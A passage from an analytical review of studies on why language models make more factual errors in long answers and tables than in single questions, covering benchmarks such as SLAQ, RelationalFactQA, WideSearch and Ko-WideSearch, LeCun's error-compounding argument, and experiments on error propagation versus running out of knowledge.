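Ul Islam and colleagues built a more direct comparison called SLAQ. They took 600 Wikipedia articles in 15 subject areas, half among the most viewed and half among the least. From each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short factual questions and one long question that combines them. For the Punic Wars, the long question covers the date of the first war, the length of the wars, the powers that fought, the name of the Carthaginian general and what he famously took to Italy. The team checked all 3,600 questions by hand and found errors in 77.

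Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) answered the short questions one at a time and the long ones in a single text. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged every fact as right or wrong. Write *S* = 1 if the model got a fact right alone and *S* = 0 if not, and let *L* do the same for the long answer. The study has four measures:

- short accuracy is the average of *S* over all facts
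- long accuracy is the average of *L*
- alignment is the share of facts for which *S* = *L*
- signed alignment is the average of a score that is +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ

Most models were 30% to 50% accurate in both formats, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Nearly all had an alignment of 73% to 78%, regardless of size. Signed alignment was negative for every model, ranging from −0.01 to −0.51, which ul Islam and colleagues call the most critical finding.

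Signed alignment adds nothing to the two accuracies, though. For any fact, the signed score equals *S* + *L* − 1, as putting in ones and zeros confirms, so signed alignment is always short accuracy plus long accuracy minus 1. It is negative whenever the two accuracies add up to less than 100%, so the result only restates that these small models got most of the questions wrong.

Alignment is more informative because it shows that for 22 to 27% of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other. Most of these were right alone and wrong in the long answer, as the assembly explanation predicts. Suppose a model gets 45% right alone and 40% right in long answers, with an alignment of 75%. Then 15% of the facts are right only when asked alone, and 10% are right only in the long answer. The model's accuracy is just five percentage points lower in long answers, although 25% of the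 facts are mismatched.

Some mismatches are also mistakes by the judge, Gemini, which agreed with a human on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. If its errors in the two formats are unrelated, it would create a false mismatch for about 12% of the facts that actually had the same result in both. That could account for more than a third of the mismatches found. When a long answer skips one of the five questions, the judge marks that fact wrong, so omissions account for some of the difference in accuracy between short and long answers.

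#### The effect of position

In long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five points per position. Ul Islam and colleagues attribute this decline to the growing load of handling several requests at once. They also found that right and wrong answers came in runs, which is relevant to error propagation.

However, the paper doesn't report how accuracy on the single questions varies by position. The prompt used to generate the questions didn't specify random order or equal difficulty. A model writing five questions from an article could easily start with the best-known facts and end with details, which would make the fifth question the hardest in either format.

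The published results suggest that the first questions were easier. Most models got between 30% and 50% of the single questions right, but accuracy on the first fact in a long answer was 51.3%. If the questions were equally hard at every position, most of these models would have done better on the first fact in a long answer than on the same fact asked alone, which is less plausible. It's unknown how much of the 21-point fall would remain after allowing for easier first questions. The team could check without a new experiment by sorting its existing single-question scores by position.

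#### Inside the models

Ul Islam and colleagues compared internal components in four small Qwen models. For each model, they chose 30 facts that it got right in both formats and 30 that it got right in only one. They then switched off the model's components one by one. The components were attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token's information further. They measured a component's importance by how much an answer token's score fell without it. For each token, they kept the smallest set of components that restored at least 90% of its score.

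When both answers were right, the components that the short and long answers shared made up 31.6% of all those in either set, against 27.2% when only one answer was right. A simple classifier that used six such measures of similarity could tell the two groups apart with 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. (The abstract has 78%.)

This difference is real, but it may be a result of the mismatch rather than its cause. Two correct answers usually contain nearly the same words, while a wrong answer contains different ones, which can involve different components even if retrieval worked properly. A better comparison group would be pairs of answers that are both wrong in different ways.

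### Many unrelated questions in one prompt

Tables and SLAQ's long questions change several things at once. Putting unrelated questions in one prompt, with their wording unchanged, isolates the effect of quantity better. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) did this by combining 3, 6, 10 or 20 tasks that a model had solved alone in three out of three attempts. The study remeasured single-task accuracy in separate runs so that lucky guesses during selection would not inflate the figure.

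On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, every model did worse when a prompt contained several questions. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, scored about seven percentage points lower with ten questions in a prompt. The open models, whose reasoning Li and colleagues could measure in detail, wrote less reasoning per question as the number of questions grew. With *k* questions, the reasoning for each was typically about *k*^−0.54 times its usual length, or 29% of it for ten questions. Questions that needed long reasoning were affected most.

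Li and colleagues tested seven models on OneWordQA, their set of 1,548 simple questions about such things as capitals, chemical symbols and dialling codes. Six of the models were at least as accurate with six questions in a prompt as with one. Qwen3.8 27B went from 93.3% to 93.4%, and a small Llama model rose from 78.0% to 84.0%. The seventh model fell from 81.5% to 28.6%, mainly because it often ignored the required answer format. The models also generally did not lose accuracy when a prompt held up to 20 questions they could reliably answer.

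This is the best evidence against the idea that recalling several facts in one answer is hard in itself. But most people would consider these facts easy, and a heavier load might still disrupt facts that a model has barely learned. Each question also names its subject, so the model never has to choose records or keep track of rows and columns. If tables cause extra errors in facts the model knows well, those two tasks are more likely causes than the number of facts.

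Li and colleagues also controlled for position, which SLAQ does not, though only for mathematics. They compared each problem in prompts of 20 with the same problem solved alone. Most models lost more accuracy towards the end of the prompt, where they also reasoned less. Qwen3.8 27B showed no such effect. A later position can therefore reduce accuracy in some models, but reasoning less is a less likely cause when the task is to recall a date.

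Even strong models do worse with much larger numbers of items, at least when the prompt supplies them. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, to classify and count. They used only items that every model classified correctly when given them one at a time. The success rate fell slightly at 20 to 100 items and was below 20% for every model at 2,000.

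The score counts a reply as correct only if the final total is exactly right, so one mistake among 2,000 items can make the reply wrong. A model that is right on each item 99.9% of the time would get all 2,000 right only about 14% of the time. The collapse therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model became much worse at judging a review. The test also involves reading supplied text, so the result is more relevant to extraction than to answering from memory.

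### Asking for a table cell by cell

*Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues, 2024) is an older study that comes closest to comparing whole tables with single questions. It collected 100 Wikipedia tables, averaging 453 cells, and had four models reproduce them from memory. In one version, the model wrote the whole table at once. In another, it first listed only the key columns, which identify each row, and then filled in each remaining cell in response to a separate prompt.

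Splitting a table into separate prompts did not help much, which is evidence against the idea that models know the facts but get them wrong while writing a table. GPT-4's F1 on cells outside the key columns was 11.5% for whole tables, 12.2% row by row, and 11.1% cell by cell. The other three models all did slightly worse cell by cell than with whole tables.

The number of rows did change. GPT-4 found 55.7% of the keys when it had to list only those, compared with 40.6% when it wrote the full table. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 42.1% and 24.7%. This fits the footballer and county examples, where extra columns also seem to have reduced the number of rows. A wide table may lead a model to stop early without making it worse at recalling the cells it does write.

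The comparison is imperfect. A cell counted as correct only if the keys of its row were also correct, and the two methods produced different sets of rows. The whole tables were shorter and may have covered mostly the better-known entries. The single-cell prompts gave the table's description and a column name rather than a natural question, so a model might have failed because of the wording. The models are also several generations old. Still, an effect as strong as the Maricopa example suggests should have shown up in tables of this size.

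Berkovitch and colleagues also found that the popularity of a table's Wikipedia page affected how well models reproduced the table, as the ordinary-error explanation predicts. Satriani and colleagues say in a footnote that popularity made no difference in their experiments, but they give no figures, and they report worse results for less common facts in their introduction.

### The re-asking test

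Asking a model separately for the fact in each wrong cell of a large set of tables would settle the point. The tools already exist. *IUQ* (2026), a method for estimating how uncertain a model is, uses a second model to write a short question for each factual claim in a long answer. The same could be done for table cells, with a program that inserts the row and column names into a few fixed question templates.

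Each question needs a fresh conversation. In the experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues, precision on lists of people was 29% when the model answered its checking questions with the draft in its context, and 36% without it. The question and the table should also define each column the same way, including its unit. Otherwise a misread column would look like a fact that the model gives correctly alone and wrongly in the table.

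The experimenters should ask for the correct cells again as well, because an unsure model will lose some of those by chance. Here are two invented models that each wrote 1,000 cells and got 800 of them right:

| | Right in both | Right only in the table | Right only alone | Wrong in both | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| Model B | 790 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 89% |

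When asked about each table cell separately, Models A and B both correct half of their 200 wrong cells, but Model A also gets an equal number of previously correct cells wrong. Only Model B is therefore less accurate in tables than on single questions. A study that asked again only about the wrong cells would miss this difference.

Chance also affects which cells of a table are wrong. Some cells that a model gets wrong in one attempt are ones it usually gets right, so accuracy on the cells marked wrong would rise on average even if the model just wrote the same table again. To correct for this, the test should have the model write each table several times, using some attempts to find the wrong cells and the others to measure how often those cells are wrong. Accuracy may also differ between the two formats because the model reasons at length about a single question but hardly at all about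 each cell of a table, so the test should include runs with reasoning turned off.

If a gap remains, two further versions of the task could locate its source:

| Version | What it adds to the one before |
|---|---|
| Every cell as its own question, in its own conversation | (starting point) |
| All the questions in one prompt, numbered and in random order | Many facts in one answer |
| A table with the names of the rows already filled in | Rows and columns |
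| The full table, from the original request | Choosing the records and applying any conditions |

A fall in accuracy at the second version would support the idea of a growing load. Random order would keep hard questions from collecting at the end. A fall at the third version would mean that the layout itself causes errors. A fall only at the last version would mean that models are good at filling in tables but bad at deciding what belongs in them. Each version should be scored only on cells that appear in all four, with missing rows counted separately, because a model that returns 51 of 3,246 counties has given no answers to check for the rest.

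None of this would be especially expensive. RelationalFactQA's reference tables contain about 94,000 cells, so testing every cell with one wording would take that many short questions per model. A random sample of a few thousand would be enough to show whether the Maricopa case is typical.

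## How ordinary cell errors add up to failed rows and tables

On RelationalFactQA, GPT-4.1 has a cell F1 of 0.654 but a row accuracy of 0.247. Under the ordinary-error explanation, part of this gap arises simply because the probabilities of getting each cell right multiply across a row. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of that part.

### Multiplying cell accuracies

Suppose every cell has the same chance *p* of being correct, and errors are independent, so that a mistake in one cell makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chances then multiply, so for a row of *k* cells,

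row accuracy = p^k

The same formula gives the chance that a whole table is correct if *k* is the number of cells in the table.

| Cell accuracy | Five-cell row fully correct | 100-cell table fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

At 90% cell accuracy, a model gets most five-cell rows right but almost never gets a whole 100-cell table right. To do that half the time, it would need about 99.3% cell accuracy.

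### Clustered errors

Real errors are rarely independent, and their arrangement strongly affects row accuracy. In a table of 20 rows with five cells each, ten wrong cells give a cell accuracy of 90%. If each wrong cell is in a different row, ten rows fail and row accuracy is 50%, but if the wrong cells fill two rows, row accuracy is 90%. Ten errors placed at random would leave about 12 of the 20 rows intact, close to the 59% from the formula.

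For the same cell accuracy, row accuracy is higher when errors cluster in the same rows. If each row has *k* cells and cell accuracy is *p*, row accuracy ranges from 1 − *k*(1 − *p*), when no two errors share a row, to *p*, when errors fill whole rows.

Errors cluster in the rows for obscure records, because a model that has little information about a county may get several of its cells wrong. A missing row is the extreme case, since all its cells are lost together. A difficult column instead spreads errors across rows. If a model gets every county's state right but only half of the areas, each wrong area causes a different row to fail.

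Errors can also cluster in particular tables. If half of a model's 100-cell tables are perfect and the other half are 80% correct, its overall cell accuracy is 90%, but half of its tables pass, compared with about 0.003% if errors were independent. Clustering doesn't show that one error caused another, because some rows and tables may contain harder facts.

### A rough check on RelationalFactQA

Satriani and colleagues note that cell F1 scores above 0.6 do "not translate to accurate tuple-level results". RelationalFactQA's tables average 5.32 attributes, so independent errors would turn GPT-4.1's 0.654 into a row accuracy of

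0.654^5.32 ≈ 0.10

The observed 0.247 is more than twice that. Row accuracy is also higher than it would be if cell errors were independent for the other eight models, and with all three ways of asking. The gap between the cell and row scores is therefore not evidence of a separate problem with putting rows together.

The calculation doesn't explain why cell F1 was only 0.654. Writing a table might have made individual cells less accurate, as in the assembly explanation. If so, the cell F1 used in the formula already includes that loss of accuracy.

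The check is also rough, because F1 is not the probability that a cell is correct. A model that returned half the expected rows, with no mistakes in them, would have a cell F1 of 0.67 and a row accuracy of 0.50, but the formula would give a row accuracy of 0.12. Missing rows could account for much of GPT-4.1's better-than-expected result. The mix of narrow and wide tables also raises actual row accuracy relative to the prediction, because narrow tables gain more from having few cells than wide ones lose from having many. But cell F1 gives credit for values in the wrong row, which makes the predicted row accuracy too high.

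### WideSearch

Benchmarks of web search report the same kinds of score for newer models. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 requests for tables, half in English and half in Chinese, adapted from real users' queries. One request is for the date, tour name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and its reference table has 533 rows.

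The team dropped any task that a model could answer completely from memory, and any that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. In a study of 100 of the remaining tasks, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task.

The scorer matches the model's rows to the reference rows by key columns, such as the concert date. It then compares the cells, using exact matching for some columns and a language model as judge for others. It reports cell F1, row F1 and the share of tables entirely correct. Row F1 combines precision and recall over whole rows, so unlike row accuracy, it penalises extra rows.

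OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a results page from a company that resells access to AI models, gives an example of how far cell, row and table scores can differ. A model had to list six clinics near Fresno, California, with county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. It found three and got one clinic's Saturday hours wrong. The reference table had 30 cells, and the model filled in 15, 14 of them correctly, so its cell F1 was 62%. Two of its three rows were fully correct, which gives a row F1 of 44%, and the table as a whole failed.

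In the original 2025 tests, the best system used several copies of OpenAI's o3 that divided up the work. It got 5.1% of whole tables right, with a row F1 of 37.8 and a cell F1 of 57.3. The weakest, a single copy of DeepSeek-R1, got 0.4% of whole tables right, with a row F1 of 20.7 and a cell F1 of 41.3.

Wong and colleagues also gave 20 of the tasks to ten people, who worked alone and could use any tools, including AI assistants. They got 20% of the tables right, with a row F1 of 69.2 and a cell F1 of 82.4. A large gap between cell and table scores is normal when a table has hundreds of cells and one mistake fails it, so the gap doesn't show that people are especially bad at combining facts into tables.

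#### Newer results

Three sets of results from 2026 show how much has improved. *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5 mini divides up each request and up to ten copies of Gemini 3 Flash search in parallel, sharing findings in a common document. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, SearchOS, that keeps a map of unfilled cells. OpenRouter tested single models that could read only search excerpts, not full pages, and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best cell F1 in August 2026.

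The table compares these with the 2025 results. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) gives WideSearch's median width as six columns, so the "independent" column is cell F1 raised to the sixth power. This estimate is as rough as the check on RelationalFactQA.

| System | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Row F1 if errors were independent | Whole tables correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several copies of o3 (2025) | 57.3 | 37.8 | 4 | 5.1% |
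| One person (2025) | 82.4 | 69.2 | 31 | 20.0% |
| Web2BigTable (2026) | 80.1 | 63.5 | 26 | 38.5% |
| SearchOS, best of three runs (2026) | 80.3 | 56.5 | 27 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 84.0 | not reported | 35 | 21.0% |

Web2BigTable's 38.5% is the highest whole-table score here, but it may not carry over to new kinds of request. The system learned how to divide up tasks from 20 practice requests, which the team made by changing details such as the time range in WideSearch's requests. Without what it learned, it got only 7.0% of tables right. When the SearchOS team ran Web2BigTable with a different model, GLM-5, it scored lower, with a cell F1 of 73.8 and a row F1 of 54.5.

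The whole-table results differ even more from what independent errors would produce. According to Wong and colleagues, only two of the 200 reference tables have fewer than 100 cells. If errors were independent, a model with 84% cell accuracy would get every cell of a 100-cell table right about three times in 100 million. GPT-5.6 Sol got 21 of 100 tables right, which would require a cell accuracy of at least 98.5% if errors were independent.

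The most likely reason is that some tables are much easier than others. If 21 of 100 tables have a cell F1 of 100% and the overall average is 84%, the other 79 average about 80%. Repeated runs in the 2025 tests also suggest this. If the team of o3 copies had the same 5.1% chance of success on every table, four attempts would have produced at least one perfect version of about 19% of the tables. The actual share was 9.5%, so the successes tended to fall on the same tables.

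Wong and colleagues also had the model Kimi K2 attempt each request 128 times. When only the best attempt at each table counted, cell F1 came close to 80, but the model got fewer than 20% of the tables entirely right. They conclude that the difficulty is getting everything right at once, since finding a single fact is not especially hard. Ordinary cell errors could explain this result, because even a small error rate leaves few large tables perfect.

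#### Mistakes by the scorer

A scorer's mistakes compound in the same way. WideSearch's scorer, with GPT-4.1 as judge, agreed with human experts 98.0% of the time. If the other 2% were all correct cells that it wrongly rejected, scattered at random, a perfect 100-cell table would pass only 13% of the time. The real effect must be smaller, since Web2BigTable passed 38.5% of the time. Some disagreements are presumably wrong cells that the scorer accepted, and many probably concern the same few ambiguous columns. Still, a scorer error rate that hardly affects cell F1 can noticeably lower whole-table success.

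### Ko-WideSearch

Jeong's benchmark applies the same idea to Korean sources, with 228 tables totaling 4,262 rows. An AI agent built the tables by searching the web, and automatic checks confirmed that the rows were complete and the values matched a second search. One task is to list every low-cost airline flying in Korea as of June 2026, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and fleet size.

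Jeong tested twenty systems, giving each one attempt per table. Row F1 ranged from 15.9 for GPT-5.4-nano to 53.7 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also got the most tables entirely right, at 19.3%. Ten systems got fewer than 10% of tables entirely right, although Jeong says that most did.

The systems were much better at finding the right rows than at filling them in. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 for listing the right entities and 74.3 for the cells in the rows it matched. (Jeong calls the first score "Item-F1", which in WideSearch means cell F1.) Rows have about 3.4 cells to fill in on average, so independent errors would give

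0.928 × 0.743^3.4 ≈ 0.34

and the actual row F1 of 0.537 is again well above this. The many narrow tables explain part of the difference.

Strict matching accounts for little of the low row scores. For nine systems, Jeong had a language model recheck rejected names, places and free text, and accept other ways of writing the same answer. This raised row F1 by 0.8 to 4.9 points.

#### Length and width

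Jeong also grouped the tables by number of rows. Average row F1 was 35.4 for tables with 8 to 15 rows, 31.2 for 16 to 30 rows, and 35.0 for more than 30. This is roughly what the ordinary-error explanation predicts, because the formula for a row depends on the number of cells in it, not on the number of rows in the table.

However, this comparison may understate the harm from length. Jeong points out that many of the longest tables cover sports seasons, which are easy to list systematically, so their facts may be easier to get right.

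GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini both scored lower on Jeong's wider tables. The easy tables typically have two cells to fill in per row, while the hard ones typically have five and include rows that need two keys, such as a province and an election. GPT-5.5's row F1 fell from 58.9 on the easy tables to 48.1 on the hard ones, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 42.6 to 18.8.

Multiplying per-cell accuracy would by itself produce a larger drop than the one observed. If GPT-5.5 got 58.9% of two-cell rows right, its accuracy per cell would be about 77%, and it would get only 27% of five-cell rows right. So we can explain these results without assuming that wide tables are especially difficult for the model, though two thirds of the hard tables are also about sports seasons.

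Lan, Henry and colleagues (2026) present some contrary evidence on length in *Table-as-Search*. They divided 50 WideSearch tasks into five groups by table size and found that ordinary search agents did much worse on the largest tables. Their own system, which stores its progress in an external database, was 1.7 points ahead in the second-largest group and 13.3 points ahead in the largest.

With only about ten tasks in each group, chance could explain some of this. But WideSearch's tables are also much larger than Jeong's, which have at most 46 rows. Wong and colleagues report that WideSearch's tables average 939 cells in English and 2,001 in Chinese, although Lan and colleagues give an average of only 275. An agent that can handle a table of 40 rows could still lose track in one with 500.

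#### Search and memory

The finding that results stay flat as length increases may not apply to tables written from memory. A search agent that finds the page for a football season can copy out all the teams, and the last team is no harder to find than the first. A model working from memory usually has to recall more obscure entries as the list gets longer. The agent can also look up a missing value, while the model can only guess or leave a gap.

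In RelationalFactQA, a closed-book benchmark, Satriani and colleagues found that row accuracy fell as the expected number of cells grew. The number of cells is rows times columns, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length, and wider tables would lower row accuracy even if length had no effect. They suspect that the problems they found persist when a model can consult documents, but they didn't test this.

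Search also introduces errors. Wong and colleagues describe agents that gave up after one failed query, misread a relevant page or filled gaps from memory when they found nothing. A low row score in a search task may reflect any of these, so it doesn't measure how well the model recalls or assembles facts.

### LeCun's argument about long answers

LeCun's argument that long outputs are almost certain to fail uses the same multiplication, token by token. In a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024), who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, showed a slide stating that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", meaning models that write one token at a time. He supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so that for an answer of *n* tokens

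P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He made the same claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

A table of 357 tokens, the average length in RelationalFactQA, would have a 70% chance of being fully correct if the error rate per token, *e*, were 0.1%, and about a 3% chance if it were 1%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on *e* and on whether it stays the same throughout the answer.

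The published replies mostly accept the algebra but dispute the assumptions. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a podcast interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether training might instead pull a model back towards the truth, and Sawtell-Rickson considers this a reasonable objection.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds that the formula treats every error as unrecoverable. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems behave this way, especially those that check their own output. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that text can drift away from what a model saw in training and still be coherent and true.

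A writer can correct an earlier mistake later in an essay, but under strict scoring, one wrong cell in a submitted table fails the whole table. An agent can still correct cells in a draft before submitting it.

When LeCun's formula is applied to tables, its weakest assumption is a constant error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues object that a small share of tokens carries most of the risk. This fits tables well, since column separators carry almost no risk, while the first digits of an obscure county's area carry a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol's WideSearch results, 84% cell F1 and 21% perfect tables, also can't come from one constant, independent error rate. The formula correctly implies that long outputs offer more chances to fail, but it greatly underestimates how often a real system gets a large table completely right.

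### Choosing a score

The best score depends on how people will use the table. Cell F1 suits a draft that someone will check and correct, because it roughly reflects how much work is left. Row F1 suits a table that people use to look up single records. Someone phoning a clinic needs its name, number and opening hours all to be right, but an error in another clinic's row doesn't affect that caller.

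Whole-table success matters when the result depends on every row, as with a total, a ranking or a claim that a list is complete. It also matters when software acts on a table that nobody has checked.

Jeong recommends whole-table success as the main measure but row F1 for ranking systems. Most whole-table scores are too low to separate the systems well, and a few small, easy tables can change the order. Solar-Open-2-preview got 9.7% of Jeong's tables entirely right, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, but its row F1 score was lower (24.4 versus 33.3).

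Two October 2026 papers on web agents, *Web$hell* and *FALCA*, report only cell F1 for WideSearch. But cell F1 can be a poor guide to how many tables are entirely correct. In OpenRouter's tests with the same search provider and search budget, GPT-5.6 Sol had a cell F1 of 84.0% and Claude Opus 5 had 68.2%, but they got almost the same share of tables entirely right, 21.0% and 20.2%.

Row scores should also be reported with the number of columns. If errors are independent, a model with 90% cell accuracy would get 81% of two-cell rows right but only 59% of five-cell rows. An equally accurate model can therefore look much worse on a benchmark with wider tables.

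## Whether errors cause more errors or knowledge runs out

Long answers tend to be less accurate than short ones, and their later parts less accurate than their earlier parts. Error propagation, in which early errors cause later ones, and facts exhaustion, in which the model runs out of facts it knows, would both produce this decline. To tell them apart, an experiment has to change the earlier errors while keeping the later facts the same.

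### False reasons for a wrong answer

The idea that errors cause more errors owes much to the 2023 snowballing study, in which GPT-4 wrongly answered that a number wasn't prime and then gave a false factorisation. Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 yes/no questions for each of three tasks. The first task was to decide whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The second was to decide whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third was to decide whether a series of flights connected two cities, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. The correct answer was always yes for the first task and no for the other two.

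ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before showing any reasoning. Whenever that answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. Asked whether any US senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered "Yes" and named John P. Hale. In a new conversation, it correctly said that Hale had gone to Bowdoin College.

| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers out of 500 | ChatGPT: share with reasons it rejected separately | GPT-4: wrong answers out of 500 | GPT-4: share with reasons it rejected separately |
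|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 339 | 37% | 374 | 93% |
| Senators | 153 | 64% | 435 | 74% |
| Flights | 410 | 97% | 442 | 94% |

Averaged over the three tasks, ChatGPT rejected about two thirds of its false reasons and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These shares may overstate how well the models recognise their mistakes. The right reply to a check on a false reason was always "No", so a model that leaned towards "No" would score well anyway. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected true claims.

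Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Many of the errors therefore came from answering before reasoning. But 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers still contained a false step that the model rejected when asked about it separately.

Only the senator questions test recalled facts. The prime-number questions require calculation, and the flight questions supply the facts in the prompt. In all three tasks, a wrong first word also needs a false claim to support it, which is rarely true of an error in a list of facts.

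### Longer biographies

Zhao and colleagues tested more ordinary writing by asking GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in FActScore, changing only the requested length. A program checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if it found no support there, against Google results. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects that weren't people, such as viruses and buildings, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

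The added text is less precise than these averages suggest. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are 94.5% precise, the other 400 must be about 89.5% precise to bring the average down to 90.5%. The error rate would nearly double after the first 100 words, from 5.5% to 10.5%. Some of this increase may be due to the checking program, which agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims. It counts a claim as false if it finds no support, and support is harder to find for true but obscure details, which are probably more common in long biographies.

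To test for facts exhaustion, the team kept each reply at 400 words and changed the number of topics it covered. In one version, GPT-4o wrote one reply about a person's early life and another about their career. In the other version, it wrote two replies that each had 200 words on each topic, so each topic still got 400 words in total. The two-topic replies were more precise in all three pairings of topics, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 88.3% with two topics per reply and 86.0% with one.

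The replies were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. The model running out of knowledge can, because 200 words about someone's early life require fewer obscure details than 400. This doesn't entirely rule out errors causing more errors, since an error about someone's childhood might affect other claims about their childhood more than claims about their career.

Even the two-topic replies were less precise than the 500-word biographies, in which GPT-4o could choose what to write about. A model filling in a table doesn't have that choice either.

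Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the amount of preceding text matters. GPT-4o wrote between 100 and 500 words about a person's early life, followed by 200 words about their career. The career section was 92.5% precise after the shortest opening and 92.3% precise after one of about 400 words. When the opening was about the person's private life instead, precision rose from 92.5% to 92.8%. A few hundred words of earlier text therefore did not measurably reduce precision. The average RelationalFactQA table is about that long, but the largest are far longer.

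#### A false first sentence

To test propagation directly, the team had GPT-4o falsify the first sentence of each biography and then continue from either the original or the false version. In one example, Harrison Ford's date of birth changes from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943. The rest of the biography was 90.79% precise after the original sentence and 91.17% after the false one. If early errors generally caused later ones, precision should have fallen.

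But the change was mild. Precision fell from 97% in the original sentences to 83% in the falsified ones, so only about one claim in seven had become false. A wrong birth date also constrains little of the later text, since it has almost no bearing on which films an actor made.

In one printed example, the false sentence moves the radio presenter Mike Trivisonno from Cleveland to Cincinnati, but the model's next sentence still places his show in Cleveland. The new version also omits his date of birth, which GPT-4o had got wrong in the original. Omitting errors like this can raise a biography's precision even when it starts with a false sentence.

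The experiments that changed the length, the topics or the first sentence used only GPT-4o. Their results are good evidence that running out of knowledge affects biographies and that a minor early error does little harm. They don't show what happens after an error that later facts depend on.

### Stronger changes to the earlier text

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, put 200 SimpleQA questions to three models, the largest being GPT-OSS-120B, and found 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

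Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong one worked about as well as replacing it with the right one, so this is weaker evidence of propagation than it looks. In the 97 cases where the model continued after both replacements, 54.6% of the continuations had no errors after the right fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong fact, a difference small enough to be chance. When asked the question again by itself, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the first error was nearly always due to missing knowledge.

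Some of the fall from 92.5% probably comes from how the team chose the answers. They selected answers in which further claims built on a wrong fact, so nearly all already had later errors. A new continuation might well have fewer errors even if the wrong fact stayed in place. To measure this, the team would have to generate several new continuations from the original wrong fact, using random sampling instead of always picking the most probable token as they did.

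None of the 111 original answers corrected its first error, although Arbuzov and colleagues describe self-correction partway through an answer as routine. The difference may be that a model can fix a reasoning mistake by working further, but writing more doesn't give it a fact it never learned.

The best evidence that errors can cause errors comes from a task that requires no recall. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) gave models a DNA sequence and asked for its complement, which swaps A with T and C with G. They edited each model's partial answer, making correct letters wrong or wrong letters correct, and had the model write the next letter again. The correct next letter was the same each time, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the results.

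The models made more mistakes when the earlier text contained more errors. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Adding errors to the earlier text increased mistakes more than correcting errors reduced them. Accuracy also fell as the answer got longer, but 95% of that drop came within roughly the first 67 letters.

Sinha and colleagues got a similar result with running totals. But in both tasks, the model works from information in the prompt and has to keep track of its place. A wrong letter doesn't match the DNA sequence, which may make it harder for the model to find its place. Recalling Maricopa County's area doesn't depend on Cook County's in this way, so these results are more relevant to extracting a long table from a document than to writing one from memory.

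Errors may also spread when an answer needs the same fact twice. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues put a false statement in a short text and asked models about it. Small models with the standard attention-based design usually repeated the falsehood, even when they had answered correctly without the text. The prompt included examples instructing them to answer from the text, so the result partly measures instruction-following. Still, it suggests that a wrong value in one record could easily reappear in a linked record.

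### Runs of right and wrong answers

Researchers have also looked at how often one error follows another in unaltered text. Chakrabarti had models write answers on 401 topics from the LongFact++ prompt set, and had Claude check each claim by web search. The table covers only answers with both supported and unsupported claims.

| Model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
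|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

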